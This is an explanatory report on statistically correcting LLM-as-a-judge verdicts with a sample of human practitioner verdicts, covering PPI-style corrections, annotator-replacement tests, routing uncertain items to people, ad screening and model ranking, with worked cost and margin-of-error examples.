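On this sample, the model chose A 59 per cent of the time and practitioners 52 per cent, so the correction is −7 points and the corrected estimate is 53 per cent. The two disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, so Var(practitioner − model) is 0.25 − 0.07², or 0.245. The variance of the estimate is 0.24/5,000 + 0.245/200, or about 0.00127. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of that, or 7.0 points. The 200 practitioner verdicts alone would have given 52 per cent with a margin of 6.9 points, so adding the model's 5,000 verdicts made the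 estimate slightly less precise.

A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's verdicts less weight:

estimate = practitioners' average + λ × (model's average on the large set − model's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of λ that minimises the variance, and here that value is about 0.49.

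| Method | A's estimated win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 60% | ±1.4 points, ignoring its bias |
| Practitioners alone | 52% | ±6.9 points |
| Simple correction | 53% | ±7.0 points |
| Tuned correction | 52.5% | ±6.0 points |

The tuned estimate is as precise as one from about 264 practitioner verdicts alone. It therefore saves 64 practitioner verdicts, worth $480, at a cost of about $52 for model verdicts. It still doesn't establish that A is better, although the model's uncorrected 60 per cent would have looked conclusive.

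The correction can also reveal a difference that a biased judge misses. In a simulated example, Arawjo compares two versions of written feedback for people practising job interviews, one plainer and shorter than the other. The judge tends to score long text higher, and it puts the plainer version 0.08 points behind out of 25, effectively a tie. With human scores for only 15 items in each version, the corrected estimate puts the plainer version 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5 points built into the simulation. An agency that asked a model to judge tightened copy could miss an improvement in the same way.

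The method depends on practitioners judging a random sample of pairs. If they judge only the pairs that look interesting, the language model's average error on those pairs may differ from its error on the rest. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human verdicts for each condition and tuning the model's prompt on separate items. Tuning the prompt on the sample itself will make the model look more accurate there than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

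### How much the correction can save

As the number of model verdicts grows, the share of practitioner verdicts saved approaches the square of the correlation between the model's and practitioners' verdicts on single items. The table applies this to the 780 verdicts needed to detect a win rate of 55 per cent. It also shows how often the model must agree with a practitioner to reach each correlation, assuming each side wins about half the time.

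| Correlation | Agreement needed | Greatest saving | Practitioner verdicts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 780 | $5,850 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 710 | $5,325 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 585 | $4,390 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 49% | 398 | $2,985 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 148 | $1,110 |

Disagreement among practitioners limits how many of their verdicts even an ideal judge can save. In the earlier example of copywriters who split 70 to 30 on every pair, the best possible judge has a correlation of about 0.4 with individual verdicts, so it could save at most 16 per cent of them.

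Real results on matters of taste fall in a similar range. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of persuasive arguments, found a correlation of 0.493 between a model's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument. The square of that is 0.24, which would mean a saving of about 24 per cent. The saving would be smaller for single verdicts, because one person's choice is harder to predict than the average of several. In Han and Kim's chat study, the best judge's kappa of 0.30 would correspond to a saving of about 9 per cent.

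Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a model judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and not when it is below 0.2. For evenly split comparisons, those thresholds correspond to agreement of about 82 and 72 per cent. The rank correlations in *Creativity Benchmark* can't be used here because they compare lists of models, not verdicts on individual ideas.

For tasks with right answers, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters because companies often want to test a new model that may be better than any available judge.

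### When may a model replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model can take a human judge's place. The test leaves out each human judge in turn and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining judges. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it qualifies if it passes this comparison with at least half of the human judges.

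That test requires the same people to judge every item, which is rarely possible with crowds or busy practitioners. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, the test draws several human verdicts, typically three, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. The model passes if the results rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of error. For example, the trained readers in the author-style experiment had a kappa of 0.41 on prompted text. If kappa is the measure of agreement, their disagreement is 0.59, so agreement in the panel that includes the model would have to stay above about 0.35.

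Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35.3 per cent of the 201 combinations. The pass rate rose to 47.3 per cent when each judge used the best of five kinds of prompt, though some of the extra passes may be luck, since each judge had five chances. About 100 items were often enough. Having three practitioners judge 100 items at $7.50 a verdict would cost $2,250.

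The test is meaningful only if the people agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale. Agreement was well below this among the lay readers of prompted text (a kappa of 0.08) and the people in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (0.118). In the latter, the model matched the remaining people at least as well as the person it replaced in 84.1 per cent of comparisons, but this is a weak result because those people barely agreed with each other.

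A pass means the model can stand in for one typical member of a panel. It doesn't justify replacing all three members with the same model, because the panel's errors would no longer differ and cancel out. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while failing to represent a smaller group. In advertising, that group might be the few art directors who like unusual work.

### Which items should people judge?

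An agency can also use the model's verdicts for easy cases and send the doubtful ones to practitioners. A simple sign that a case is doubtful is that the model's verdict changes when the two texts swap places. This happened in about 31 per cent of cases in Ai and colleagues' ad-placement study. At that rate, sending only the doubtful pairs to practitioners would reduce the cost of judging 1,000 pairs from $7,500 to about $2,325.

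This plan has a weakness, because a judge can be consistent and wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that position bias can make a judge very confident in a wrong answer, so accepting every verdict above a confidence threshold doesn't guarantee a low error rate. The paper's method uses human-labelled pairs to set the threshold below which the judge must abstain, and limits the expected error rate among the verdicts it accepts. The guarantee holds only if new pairs resemble the labelled ones. The method also can't remove disagreement between people.

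This suggests distinguishing the judge's uncertainty that more human verdicts can reduce from uncertainty that remains because practitioners disagree. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate the two on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Buying labels for the tenth of items where the reducible uncertainty seemed highest removed 83 per cent more error than choosing items by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels worked almost as well, removing 14.3 units of error against 15.0.

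The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average confidence was 90.9 when the description contained no useful information, and 14.8 when the description was detailed and the model's predictions were almost perfect.

For advertising, practitioners should see the pairs that the language model judges inconsistently, plus a random sample of those it judges confidently. The agency should record which pairs it chose at random, because treating the doubtful pairs as a random sample would bias the correction described above.

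### Screening thousands of search ads

A model judge suits Amazon's search ads because there are millions of them and written guidelines define the common faults. Fixed rules and a model can check every ad, as in AutoEval-Main, while people review a sample.

The 200-fold saving covers only the cost of reviewing. Suppose people charge $600 to review 10,000 ads, or 6 cents each, and the checker costs $3. Based on the earlier table, the checker would accept 153 ads that reviewers would have rejected. If each of these does more than about $3.90 of damage, the losses exceed the $597 saved.

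Human time is therefore better spent on the ads the checker accepts, because its mistakes there will reach the public. If 1.7 per cent of accepted ads are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 17 faulty ads, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. Sampling shows whether the problem is growing, though it misses most of the faulty ads.

A company can also estimate the share of acceptable ads from the checker's acceptance rate:

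share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of ads the checker accepts, q₁ is the share of acceptable ads it accepts (0.908 for Amazon's checker), and q₀ is the share of unacceptable ads it rejects (0.452). The formula divides by 0.36, so it nearly triples any error in p. For example, if the checker's acceptance rate fell from 89.8 to 88 per cent, the estimate would fall from 97.2 to 92.1 per cent. Chen and Lu's team proved that the simple correction described earlier has a smaller variance than this formula in large samples. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses a judge's error rates to test whether a system meets a set standard while limiting the risk of a false result.

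### Choosing a campaign idea

These corrections estimate averages over many items. They can't show which of two particular campaign ideas is better, because a judge's average error doesn't show whether it misjudged those two.

If an agency has a hundred ideas, a model can remove those that break the brief or repeat another idea. It shouldn't discard ideas for low originality, because model judges are weak at recognising surprise. If ten ideas remain, they form 45 pairs, and five practitioners could each judge every pair for a total of about $1,690 at $7.50 a verdict, probably less for ideas under 50 words. The agency can partly guard against a bad filter by adding two or three randomly chosen rejects without telling the practitioners which they are. If a reject does well, somebody should read the other rejects.

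The agency can then ask members of the intended audience about the finalists. About 200 dog owners, each comparing the last two ideas once, would be enough to detect a 60 to 40 preference. At 37 cents each, this would cost roughly $75, though recruiting dog owners costs more than recruiting anyone available. If practitioners prefer one idea and dog owners the other, averaging the votes would hide a useful disagreement. The practitioners may have recognised an old idea, or the owners may not have understood a new one, and the written reasons should help the agency tell which.

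For an expensive campaign, the agency should also budget for a live test. Marketers have a poor record of predicting sales, so a regional trial of two finalists is a better investment than a second panel.

### Ranking models

Corrected estimates are more useful for ranking models, because a ranking depends on averages over many briefs. The model judge can compare every pair of responses, while practitioners compare a random sample that includes every model being ranked. Each of these models needs its own correction. Subtracting the same average error from all of them would not have corrected GPT-6 Luna's bias towards Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's study.

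Estimating each model's overall win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 comparisons per model. Each comparison involves two models, so sixteen models need about 3,070 comparisons, which would cost $23,000 with practitioners alone. Adding a judge whose verdicts had a correlation of about 0.63 with theirs could reduce this to about $14,000, but with a correlation of 0.3 the cost would still be about $21,000.

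Even this wouldn't rank all sixteen models. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the better of two neighbouring models typically wins only about 50.75 per cent of the time. Detecting that difference directly would take about 35,000 comparisons for a single pair of models and cost more than $260,000. Arawjo's software instead puts models in the same band when the data don't show a clear difference between them. A client can then choose within the top band by price, speed or the variety of each model's ideas.
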